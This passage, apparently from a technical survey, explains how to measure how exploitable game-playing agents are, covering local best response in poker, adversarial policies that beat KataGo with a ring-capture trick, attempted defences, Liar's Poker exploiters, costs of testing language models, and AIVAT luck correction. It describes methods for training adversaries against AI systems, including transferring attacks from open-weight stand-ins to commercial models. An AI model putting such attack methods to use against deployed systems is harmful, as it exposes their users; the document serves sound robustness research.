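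Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, although *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) describes the two as statistically indistinguishable in head-to-head play. Under the responder's most successful settings, Act1 lost about 700 mbb/h less than Slumbot. Both losses are only lower bounds on exploitability, so Slumbot could still be less exploitable than Act1. Lisý and Bowling nevertheless think a program that does substantially better on this test is probably closer to equilibrium.

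Such large losses could come from the grouping of cards or from translation. A program that has prepared for only a few bet sizes has to translate any other bet, treating it as if it were one of those. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the losses to translation, but the grouping of cards accounts for most of the loss for the two Hyperborean programs. They lost more than 4,700 mbb/h to a responder that used only their own bet sizes, which required no translation.

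### Why considering more bets can find less

A player can ignore extra options, so a true best response never does worse when it has more of them. A local best response can do worse, and both Hyperborean programs lost less to a responder with 56 bet sizes in every round than to one that could not bet at all.

The simplest example is an agent that calls every bet. Each player has 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all the public cards are out and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half of its hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, for an average profit of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, even though later cards might turn a good hand into a bad one. When Lisý and Bowling let it bet only in the last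 two rounds, it won 49.

Early bets have a second drawback against agents that sometimes fold. If a bet makes the agent fold while the pot is still small, the responder loses the chance to profit from a bigger mistake later. The responder's valuation cannot account for that chance because it assumes no further betting.

Waiting until later rounds to bet does not always help the responder, however. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) presents a neural-network agent that learned a simplified no-limit hold'em with only pot-sized and all-in bets. The agent won 519 chips a hand from a responder that could use those bets in every round, and 867 from one that could use them only in the last two. Yet it lost 46 chips a hand to a responder that could only fold, check or call. The agent was beating both betting responders after one hour of training, so a tester who relied on either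 would have missed the weakness.

It makes sense to try several menus and report the largest result, since each gives a valid lower bound. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so it's worth running the menu that produced it again on fresh hands.

The rule of thumb can also fit an agent poorly. Timbers and colleagues tested local best response on hold'em agents whose exploitability was known. It found 99% of the exploitability of an agent that always calls, which is the behaviour the rule assumes, but only 65% for one that acts uniformly at random. When they replaced the rule with a learned evaluation, the search found 99% for the random agent but only 69% for the one that always calls.

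### When the responder loses

If the responder loses, the agent may be strong or the responder may have played badly. Lisý and Bowling demonstrated this with a program that did not group cards. Its strategy took almost two terabytes of memory, even with smaller stacks of 100 big blinds and only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. A full best response using the same four actions wins 90 mbb/h from this program, but local best response, with the same actions in the last two rounds, lost 536 mbb/h. The resulting lower bound of −536 is true but useless, because exploitability can never be negative.

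The same program was very weak against bets outside its four actions. The responder won 2,403 mbb/h when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, and still won 1,849 mbb/h with just the minimum bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot. The program's strategy did not cover most of these sizes, so it had to translate them into sizes it did cover. A tester who tried only the program's own four actions would have seen the responder lose heavily and might have concluded that the program was safe.

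DeepStack, the program that Moravčík and colleagues describe, avoids translation by working out its strategy afresh at each decision, starting from the bets actually made. It beat a group of professional players overall, and local best response failed to win anything from it:

| Responder's settings | Result against DeepStack (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Fold, check or call only | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets, last two rounds | −383 ± 219 |
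| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes, second round only | −602 ± 214 |

The last two rows are the most informative. In those settings, the responder won 2,403 and 1,008 mbb/h from the program with ungrouped cards, so it could have exposed translation errors if there had been any. The researchers aimed the final setting at the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on a neural network's estimates. They claim only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search than the one that defeated the older programs.

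The size of the responder's loss doesn't measure how exploitable the agent is. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a hold'em agent for four days through self-play. Local best response lost to it by 1,623 ± 159 mbb/h, far more than it lost to DeepStack, but over 900,000 hands the new agent only drew level with a recent version of Slumbot. The large loss shows that local best response played badly against this agent, but it gives no reason to think that a true best response would win less from the new agent than from DeepStack.

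### The same agent with and without mixing

Local best response can also be adapted to games beyond poker. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) applied it to an agent for competitive Pokémon battles, in which both players secretly choose their moves at the same time. On each turn, the agent calculates an approximate equilibrium for the next few turns, which gives a probability for each of its moves. The agent won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets against human players online.

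Yu's responder knew these probabilities but not which move the agent would draw. It chose the reply that was best according to the agent's own estimates of how good each resulting position would be. The agent then played 256 games in each of several modes. A result of 50% means that the responder gained no advantage:

| How the agent chose its moves | Responder's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
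| Drew from the full calculated mix | 49.6% | 43.5–55.7% |
| Drew from a sharpened mix that favoured likely moves | 52.3% | 46.2–58.4% |
| Always played the most likely move | 77.7% | 72.2–82.4% |

The agent calculated its move probabilities the same way in every row, so whether the contest was even or lopsided depended on how it chose moves from those probabilities. Always playing the most probable move is harmless against opponents that do not adapt, and Yu used that mode when comparing versions of the agent. Developers face the same choice with a language model, which they can often set to give its most likely answer every time.

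But randomness alone does not protect an agent. Yu also replaced the equilibrium calculation with a search method that produces a mix of moves but does not aim for equilibrium. The two versions were about equally strong, with the replacement winning 51.7% of 2,048 games. Yet the responder won 83.6% of games when the replacement played its full mix, compared with 74.6% when the replacement always played its top move. The mix included many moves that a well-informed opponent could punish.

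The 49.6% result does not prove that the full mix is safe. The responder relied on the agent's own estimates, so it would have missed any weakness that came from errors in them. It also copied the agent's play when choosing a team and replacing defeated Pokémon, which left those decisions untested.

The 77.7% win rate may not strictly be a lower bound in the sense of Lisý and Bowling. The agent's calculations assume that the opponent knows the agent's reserves and hidden statistics, so a responder that uses them seems to benefit from information that a real opponent would not have. Lisý and Bowling gave their responder no such information. The comparison between modes is still informative, because the responder had the same advantage in each.

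### The cost for a language model

For every bet it considers, the responder has to determine what the agent would do with each possible hand. With n bet sizes, testing one hand can therefore take up to n × 1,326 + 1 times as much computation as playing it. Some poker programs, such as DeepStack, compute their strategy for all hands at once, which reduces the multiple to about n + 1. A language model normally outputs an action for only the hand it is given.

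With two bet sizes, the multiple is 2 × 1,326 + 1 = 2,653. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 cost about $0.38 a hand at its highest reasoning setting in March 2026. At that rate, one test hand could cost about $1,000. The model also took nearly eight minutes per ordinary hand, so a test hand could take two weeks if the tester asked the questions one at a time.

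The next table applies the same multiple to cheaper models, using prices from the same benchmark. A test of 10,000 hands would be a tenth the size of Lisý and Bowling's.

| Model | Ordinary hand | Test hand, up to | 10,000 test hands, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | $0.38 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.065 | $170 | $1.7 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.014 | $38 | $380,000 |
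| Kimi K2.5 | $0.012 | $31 | $310,000 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.0007 | $1.70 | $17,000 |

These are upper limits because the responder can skip hands that contain a card it can see, which leaves 1,081 possible hands after the first three public cards and 990 after the last. It also doesn't have to evaluate bets in rounds where it only checks or calls, although it still has to update the agent's range.

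Only the smallest model is cheap enough to test this way on a typical research budget, and it plays so poorly that ordinary matches already reveal its weakness. Even if prices fell tenfold, the GPT-5.4 test would still cost about $1 million. Newer models are not always cheaper to run. GPT-5.4 cost nearly twice as much per hand as GPT-5.3 at the same reasoning setting. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), which gave models expert guidance at each decision, reports a cost of about $0.30 a hand for the later GPT-5.5. At that price, each test hand would cost up to $800.

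Asking about only a sample of the possible hands would save more. With 50 hands and two bet sizes, the multiple falls from 2,653 to 101, and a GPT-5.4 test hand costs about $39. The responder estimates the agent's range less accurately and so plays less well, but the result is still a valid lower bound because the responder is still playing legal poker.

For the same reason, it matters less that each answer from a language model shows only one action. The responder mainly needs to know how often the agent folds across its whole range, and errors for individual hands partly cancel out in that average. Lisý and Bowling faced a similar difficulty with programs that translate bets at random, and estimated the probabilities from repeated samples. They add that the agent's actual move must come from a new, independent sample, because otherwise the responder would know the agent's random choice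 in advance.

A large weakness would be detectable in far fewer than 10,000 hands. The margin of error for Act1 was 122 mbb/h after 100,000 hands, which implies about 1,220 mbb/h after 1,000 hands, small enough to detect a loss of 3,300 mbb/h. If results against a language model vary by a similar amount, a test of 1,000 hands with 50 sampled holdings would cost about $39,000 for GPT-5.4 and $1,500 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

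The sample shrinks during play, however. If the agent raises, the responder drops every sampled hand with which the model did not raise when queried. If the model rarely mixes its actions, this will remove most of the hands within two or three decisions and may leave the responder with few or none. The responder would then have to draw new hands and query the model on the earlier decisions with those hands. This is harder if the agent's context includes the conversation from previous rounds, as in the experiments of Li, Wang and Huang. The tester must then replay each new hand from the beginning so that the model's earlier reasoning refers to the right cards.

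## Training an opponent to beat a fixed agent

Local best response uses a rule of thumb written for poker and plays badly when the rule doesn't fit the agent. A more general method is to train an opponent by trial and error against the agent being tested. This takes much more computation but no expert knowledge of the game, and the trained opponent's winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability. Researchers have used this method to beat Go programs that are far stronger than any human.

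### Why a fixed agent is easier to learn against

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Standard methods assume that an action in a given situation always has the same chance of leading to each outcome. This assumption fails when two players learn at once, because each player's improvement changes what works for the other.

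Freezing one player restores the assumption. The agent's next move then has fixed probabilities, like a roll of a die, so the responder can treat the agent as part of the rules. This is true even if the agent holds hidden cards. Given the responder's own cards and the moves so far, each hand that the agent might hold has a definite probability, and so does everything the responder might see next. Researchers call this kind of problem a Markov decision process. Its solution satisfies

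V(h) = max over a of Σ P(h′ | h, a) V(h′)

where h is everything the responder has seen, a is one of her possible actions, and the sum runs over the things h′ that she might see next. V(h) is the most she can earn on average from that point. At the end of the game it is just her payoff, and at the start it is the value of a best response.

The exact calculation finds the same quantity by visiting every position. A learning program estimates it by playing against the agent, so it can handle games far too large to traverse, but it may settle on a strategy much weaker than the best one.

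After training, the tester freezes the responder and measures its winnings in new games. The responder may use hidden information during training but not in the final test. The agent must stay fixed throughout, so the tester has to reset it if it remembers earlier games.

### Combining learning with search

A responder that learns only from wins and losses can take a very long time to work out which of its moves mattered. Timbers and colleagues sped this up with search. At each of the responder's turns, their method works as follows:

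1. Calculate how likely each possible hidden state is, given the agent's strategy and its moves so far, and draw one at random. In poker, this means guessing the agent's cards from its betting.
2. Simulate ways the game might continue from there. The agent's moves come from its actual strategy, while a neural network suggests promising moves for the responder and estimates how good the resulting positions are.
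3. Repeat with new draws, then play a move that did well across them.
4. Train the network on the results of the search, so that the next search starts from better suggestions.

The first step is the same Bayesian calculation that local best response uses. The network replaces the rule of thumb, and the search can plan several moves ahead.

The researchers tested the method in Leduc poker and liar's dice, where exact values are available for comparison. They also compared it with local best response on the two simple agents from the previous section, which play heads-up limit hold'em. Two versions of the paper give different figures for the share of true exploitability that the learned responder found. The first of its two columns matches the version published at a conference in 2022:

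| Agent | Local best response | Learned responder (conference version) | Learned responder (other version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 99% | 97% | 69% |
| Acts at random | 65% | 90% | 99% |

In both versions, the learned responder did much better than local best response against random play and somewhat worse against the agent that always calls. A tester who doesn't know how an agent behaves has reason to prefer the learned method, or to run both and keep the larger result.

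The method also works in games without hidden information, where the first step is unnecessary. Timbers and colleagues trained a responder against a copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The responder won 90% of games when AlphaZero chose moves with its neural network alone, and 65% when it also searched 800 positions per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that with this much search, AlphaZero plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

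### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked a stronger program, KataGo, which was the best publicly available Go program at the time. Many professionals use it to analyse their games. Like AlphaZero, it learned through self-play and combines a neural network with search. Players measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

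In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The attackers could place stones or pass like any other player. They could also run KataGo's network on any position, but they could not see its weights. The researchers call this grey-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it.

The adversary started as a randomly initialised network and trained only on its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network learns little from losing every game to a superhuman opponent, so the adversary first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more.

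The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training for 0.13% as long as KataGo. It exploited a detail of scoring. The adversary took one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the rules KataGo was configured for, an area containing enemy stones earns no points, even if those stones cannot survive.

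One could dismiss this as a technicality. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the outcome, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the patched program. It found a much more serious weakness, which also worked against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
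|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but searching that much would take KataGo over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often it detects the threat only one move before the capture, when it is too late to respond.

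### Why amateurs win and experts can copy the trick

The adversary that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs. It trained only against KataGo, and its search assumes that its opponent will reply as KataGo would. Its attack works only if the opponent ignores a threat to the ring of stones, and human players can easily see that threat.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, forming a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cycle because it distinguishes an exploit from better play in general. Someone could also beat KataGo by training a stronger version of it. Those wins would give an equally valid lower bound on exploitability, but we would learn little from them about any particular flaw.

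The cycle also shows that rankings can fail to predict who will win. Some researchers had argued that, in games like Go, results become more consistent as skill increases, so that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat a weaker one. KataGo's defeat shows that large exceptions remain at superhuman levels.

People can learn the exploit too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading programs.

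The trained adversary was much less adaptable than the human expert. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The human expert beat Leela Zero even when the program searched 100,000 positions per move. An adversary's low success rate against a new target is therefore weak evidence that the target lacks the flaw.

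### Defences against adversaries in Go

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which an opponent was carrying out the ring attack. This worked against the existing adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. However, after additional training equal to about half of what it had already had, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

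Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence by training new adversaries against each:

| Defence | New adversary | Defender's search (visits) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
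| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Different kind of neural network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence was the developer's own, which trained KataGo on more practice positions. It failed against new variants of the ring attack and against an unrelated trick, in which KataGo sacrifices two stones expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input even marks the moves the rule forbids.

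For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to any adversary it had trained against. It still lost to new adversaries, including one trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's training computation and without exposure to the intermediate versions.

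The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board. The developer had suggested that the network might evaluate whether a group is safe using a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly.

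A patch can also create a weakness. The ban on early passing made KataGo vulnerable in positions where passing is the only safe move. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary that learned to set up such positions, and it consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

If both sides play each colour equally often, two perfect players would each win half of their games, so an adversary's win rate below 50%, such as 42%, gives a lower bound on exploitability that is below zero. The result is still alarming because the individual games, unlike the average, reveal a weakness: the agent loses through blunders that a human would avoid.

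Tseng and colleagues assess robustness by whether an agent avoids blunders that humans would not make, how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats it, and whether the agent can overcome its weaknesses by thinking longer. None of the defended programs matched humans at avoiding such blunders, but the defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. Longer search also helped against a separately trained adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original ring attack had remained effective as KataGo searched more.

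### Solly and the three-player problem

Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods designed to approach an equilibrium might be more robust than ordinary self-play. One of these methods produced DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to train Solly, which plays a small version of Liar's Poker.

In this version, each player holds three digits, each 1, 2 or 3. Players take turns either making rising bids on how many times a digit appears in all the hands combined or challenging the last bid. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder can let the bid stand or make one higher bid. If the final bid is successful, the bidder wins one unit from each of the other players; otherwise, the bidder pays each of them one unit.

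Dewey and colleagues saved copies of Solly at different stages of its training and trained exploiters against each copy. Each exploiter was a small neural network that learned for a million steps of play, and each seat had a separate exploiter. In the three-player game, one exploiter faced two copies of Solly. The exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round from an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 from more advanced ones. They could have won at most 2 units a round, by making a successful bid every time.

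Solly clearly became harder for this kind of exploiter to beat. An exploiter with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so network size probably wasn't the limit. A better learning algorithm or a longer training run might still do better, and Dewey and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds.

With three players, the score also has a more limited meaning, because it measures only how much one player could gain by abandoning Solly's strategy while the other two keep to it. When Solly plays against copies of itself, every unit one player wins comes from another, so the payoffs in the three seats add up to zero. The exploiters' average score is therefore a lower bound on NashConv divided by three.

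This tests how close Solly is to an equilibrium, but it doesn't measure Solly's worst case. In a real game, both of Solly's opponents could depart from its strategy, and together they might do more damage than one exploiter can alone.

A test with language models shows that an agent's results can depend on how its opponents' strategies interact. Solly beat OpenAI's o3 in the two-player game, winning 9 units per 100 hands. Against two copies of o3, Solly lost 3 units per 100 rounds, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. Dewey and colleagues think the two copies were in effect colluding unintentionally. Both bid honestly, so their bids revealed their hands to each other, and the copy that acted just before Solly benefited most. An exploiter that plays against two copies of Solly cannot reveal this kind of problem.

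In the two-player game, where exploitability has its usual meaning, a trained exploiter won 12 ± 3 units per 100 hands from Solly. This is enough to establish that Solly has a weakness. Elite human players, including former Wall Street traders, won 4 ± 10 units per 100 hands, which is too noisy to show whether they exploited Solly less than the trained exploiter did.

### Reading a failed attack

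As with local best response, a successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it has none. Several attacks in the Go experiments failed, and a tester who stopped there would have been misled into thinking the agent was hard to exploit.

In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the adversaries did relatively poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, which made those three versions of KataGo look fairly secure. But the final adversary beat all of the earlier defenders, even when the defenders searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three versions were no more robust than the last version, and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck during training.

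The separately trained adversary stopped improving after about 1,400 days of computation on a single V100, an older data-centre chip, when it was winning 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The plateau was due to that training run rather than the defender, since the final adversary from the nine rounds won 42% of games against the same defender at sixteen times as much search. That adversary had trained for much longer and against a series of earlier defenders.

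Years without a known exploit are not strong evidence that an agent is hard to exploit either. Players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their work.

The attacker's type of access to the agent also matters. The adversaries in Go could query KataGo's network without limit. An attacker who sees only the moves played must learn to predict the agent from experience, which may take many more games. If an attack with restricted access fails, it therefore shows only that the agent resisted that kind of attacker.

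### Exploitability as a curve

Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly, so a perfect opponent could presumably beat every current program almost every time. Exact exploitability would therefore barely distinguish a good program from a bad one, as in the chess example. A more useful measure is how much an attacker gains for a given amount of effort.

Wang and colleagues provide enough data to draw part of this curve. The next table shows how their adversary's win rate against the patched KataGo, at 4,096 visits, rose with training:

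| Training (days on one V100) | Share of KataGo's own training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

Most of the gain came early in training, so a report that gave only the last row would make the attack seem to require about twice as much compute as necessary. The shares are, if anything, too high, because the researchers could only estimate a minimum for the compute used in KataGo's own training.

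If a tester keeps the best adversary found so far, measured exploitability never falls as training effort increases and never exceeds the agent's true exploitability. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the true value is probably higher than the last measurement. If it has levelled off, stronger adversaries may still exist that the training method can't find, as happened in Go.

Any such result should come with the training budget, the type of access, and the number of attempts, including failures. The budget should cover both computation and the number of games. The ring adversary trained against KataGo used 14% as much computation as KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because it spent much of its training against versions that searched heavily, so each game took more computation. The number of attempts matters because training is unreliable. If about one run in three gets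 stuck, as in the nine rounds in Go, a single failure is weak evidence that the agent is hard to beat. Three failures would be stronger evidence, though less so if all three used the same method and starting point.

The report should also include the agent's settings. The same adversary won either 81% or 4% of its games, depending on how long the defender searched. How much a language model reasons before each move may matter just as much.

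### Training against a language model

A responder that learns by trial and error has a large advantage when the agent is a language model, because it needs only the moves the model actually makes. Local best response requires finding out what the model would do with hundreds of other hands. The search method of Timbers and colleagues requires this too, because it calculates how likely each hidden hand is.

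The difficulty is that training takes many games. The first adversary against KataGo needed about 92,000 games and the second about a million. At the prices that Provost and colleagues found for poker in March 2026, a million hands would cost about $380,000 against GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, $14,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and $700 against GPT-5.4 Nano. The GPT-5.4 hands would take 15 years if played one after another, so the tester would have to run many at once. Hold'em might also require far more than a million hands, because luck obscures the effect of each decision.

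Smaller games are more practical. The exploiters that faced Solly learned from a million steps. Training them against a language model instead would require roughly a million replies from the model in a two-player game. Dewey and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used about 4,000 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per decision in Liar's Poker, compared with 127 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the same test would take about four billion tokens with GPT-5.4 and 127 million with Gemini. Dewey and colleagues trained exploiters only against Solly, but they expected that people who adapt their play would easily beat the language models, because the models rarely bluffed and treated other players' bids as truthful.

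Training against a substitute that is easier to run would take fewer resources. In Go, the adversary predicted KataGo's moves from KataGo's network alone, without simulating its search, and still won most games against versions that searched millions of positions. A tester could similarly train a responder against a language model with its reasoning turned off, then measure how much the responder wins with reasoning turned on. The tester could also train against a model with public weights and test the result on a commercial one. Wang and colleagues warn that real attackers could do the same.

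Whatever the responder trained on, its winnings in the final test are a valid lower bound on the exploitability of the model it faces there. If it wins nothing, the stand-in it trained against may just have had different weaknesses from the tested model. The same bound applies if the responder is itself a language model, such as a small model trained to exploit a larger one in bargaining, but it has its usual meaning only in zero-sum games.

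Keeping the agent fixed is easy with a downloaded model, since the tester controls the weights, prompt and settings. A company that hosts a model may update it during a training run that lasts for weeks. If the opponent then does poorly in the final test, the reason could be that it trained against the old version rather than that the new version is harder to exploit.

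## Matches against a near-optimal opponent

Training an opponent to beat a language model can take a million games. Playing the model against an existing strong program takes far fewer. The program plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponent. In poker, a few thousand hands can give a useful result if the tester corrects for luck, but the test misses some weaknesses that a best response would exploit.

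### Two kinds of mistake

Provost and colleagues divide mistakes in two-player zero-sum games into two types. An expected-value (EV) mistake is choosing an action that the equilibrium never uses and that loses value even against a perfect opponent, such as folding a pair of aces before the first bet. A frequency mistake is choosing an action that the equilibrium uses, but too often or too rarely.

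An equilibrium opponent gains only from EV mistakes. If an equilibrium strategy sometimes calls and sometimes raises with the same hand, the two actions must earn the same amount against an equilibrium opponent, because otherwise the player would gain by always choosing the better one. A player who always calls with that hand therefore loses nothing to this opponent, although a different opponent might exploit the habit. In rock-paper-scissors, every action earns zero against uniformly random play, so EV mistakes are impossible and every weakness is a frequency mistake. The Kuhn poker player who never bluffs also makes a frequency mistake.

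If both sides play each seat equally often, the agent's average loss to any opponent is a lower bound on its exploitability. Against an equilibrium opponent, this loss also equals the total expected value the agent loses per game through EV mistakes. This is slightly less exact when the opponent is only close to equilibrium, because the loss then leaves out the effect of some EV mistakes and includes the effect of some frequency mistakes.

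### Luck in a poker match

Results in this kind of match usually come in big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100). A strong professional wins around 5 bb/100, which equals 50 mbb/h. A single hand can easily swing by more than the professional wins in a hundred hands. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a no-limit hold'em program play itself for a million hands with stacks of 100 big blinds, and the result of one hand had a standard deviation of 13 big blinds.

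The standard error of an average over n hands is the standard deviation divided by √n. For 5,000 hands it is 18 bb/100, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 36 bb/100, or seven times a strong professional's win rate.

Matches against people are especially difficult because people play slowly. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico and beat it by more than 9 bb/100, which professionals consider huge. But with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the margin of error after that many hands is also about 9 bb/100, and Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

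### How AIVAT corrects for luck

Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT (the action-informed value assessment tool) to get more information from each hand. It needs a value function, a rough estimate of how much the agent will win from any position. It works best when the tester knows the action probabilities of at least one player. In a match between a language model and a poker program, the program can supply these, so the tester doesn't need the language model's probabilities.

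AIVAT makes three adjustments to the result of a hand:

1. **The cards.** For each card dealt, it adds the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the estimated value after the card that did come.
2. **The program's random choices.** It does the same for each of the program's actions, using the program's own probabilities.
3. **The program's hidden cards.** It replaces the program's actual hand with an average over all the hands it could have held, giving more weight to hands with which it was more likely to bet as it did. The model can't see these cards, so it would have played the same way whichever hand the program held.

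The correction in the first two steps is

c = Σ p(a) v(a) − v(a₀)

where p(a) is the probability of each card or action a, v(a) is the estimated value after it, and a₀ is the one that occurred. On average, v(a₀) equals Σ p(a) v(a), so the correction averages zero no matter how bad the estimates are. AIVAT is therefore unbiased, and an agent can't improve its expected score by playing to suit the value function.

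For example, suppose the last card helps the agent one time in four. The agent wins 50 chips on average if the card comes and loses 10 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 5. The value function wrongly estimates these figures as +60 and −20, which average zero. AIVAT subtracts 60 chips when the card comes and adds 20 when it doesn't, so the corrected results are −10 and +10. These still average 5 chips, since +10 occurs three times as often, but the gap between them shrinks from 60 chips to 20.

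The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. In the no-limit test, the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 4.0 big blinds, a factor of 3.2, so the same precision required about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by only 18%.

That test used a crude value function, taken from a very small abstraction of the game. Better value estimates can remove more of the luck. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) analysed 71,439 hands that language-model agents in 15 configurations played against GTO Wizard AI, the poker program that Provost and colleagues use. AIVAT reduced the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a median factor of 54, so one corrected hand gave about as much information as 54 uncorrected ones.

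The guarantee fails if someone chooses the value function after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using hands from an experiment in which people played against Pluribus, a six-player poker program. They first searched for the value function that made the corrected results vary least. With this function, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They then tuned the function for statistical significance and could make it appear either that every player had won or that every player had lost.

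Stopping a match as soon as one player seems to be ahead also produces false results. Li, Chen and Huang simulated 2,000 matches between equally good players and checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th. A tester who stopped as soon as the interval put one player ahead would have declared a false winner in 61% of the matches. An interval designed for continuous checking reduced this to about 10%, still twice the intended rate. Fixing the number of hands in advance avoids the problem.

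### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

GTO Wizard ("GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal") sells software for studying poker. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues at the company published a benchmark in which language models play no-limit hold'em against its program, GTO Wizard AI. The program works out its strategy during play, using neural networks trained through self-play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands.

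Each model played 5,000 hands, with stacks reset to 200 big blinds after every hand. The prompt described the current hand in text, and the models had no calculators or other tools. The 14 model configurations with published costs took 1,930 hours to run and cost $5,208 in total. Every model faced the same opponent, unlike in tournaments such as Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, where models play each other.

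The next table shows a selection of the results in bb/100. Provost and colleagues' summary table gives one standard error for some models and a 95% margin, about twice as wide, for others. The figures here are all single standard errors, taken from their detailed results:

| Player | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error | Actual chips won | Cost of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 | $1,041 |
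| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 | $1,915 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 | $323 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 | $72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 | $59 |
| GPT-5.4 (no reasoning) | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 | – |
| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 | – |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 | $403 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 | – |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a player who folds at every opportunity. Folding every hand would lose 75 bb/100, but that player loses somewhat less, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.

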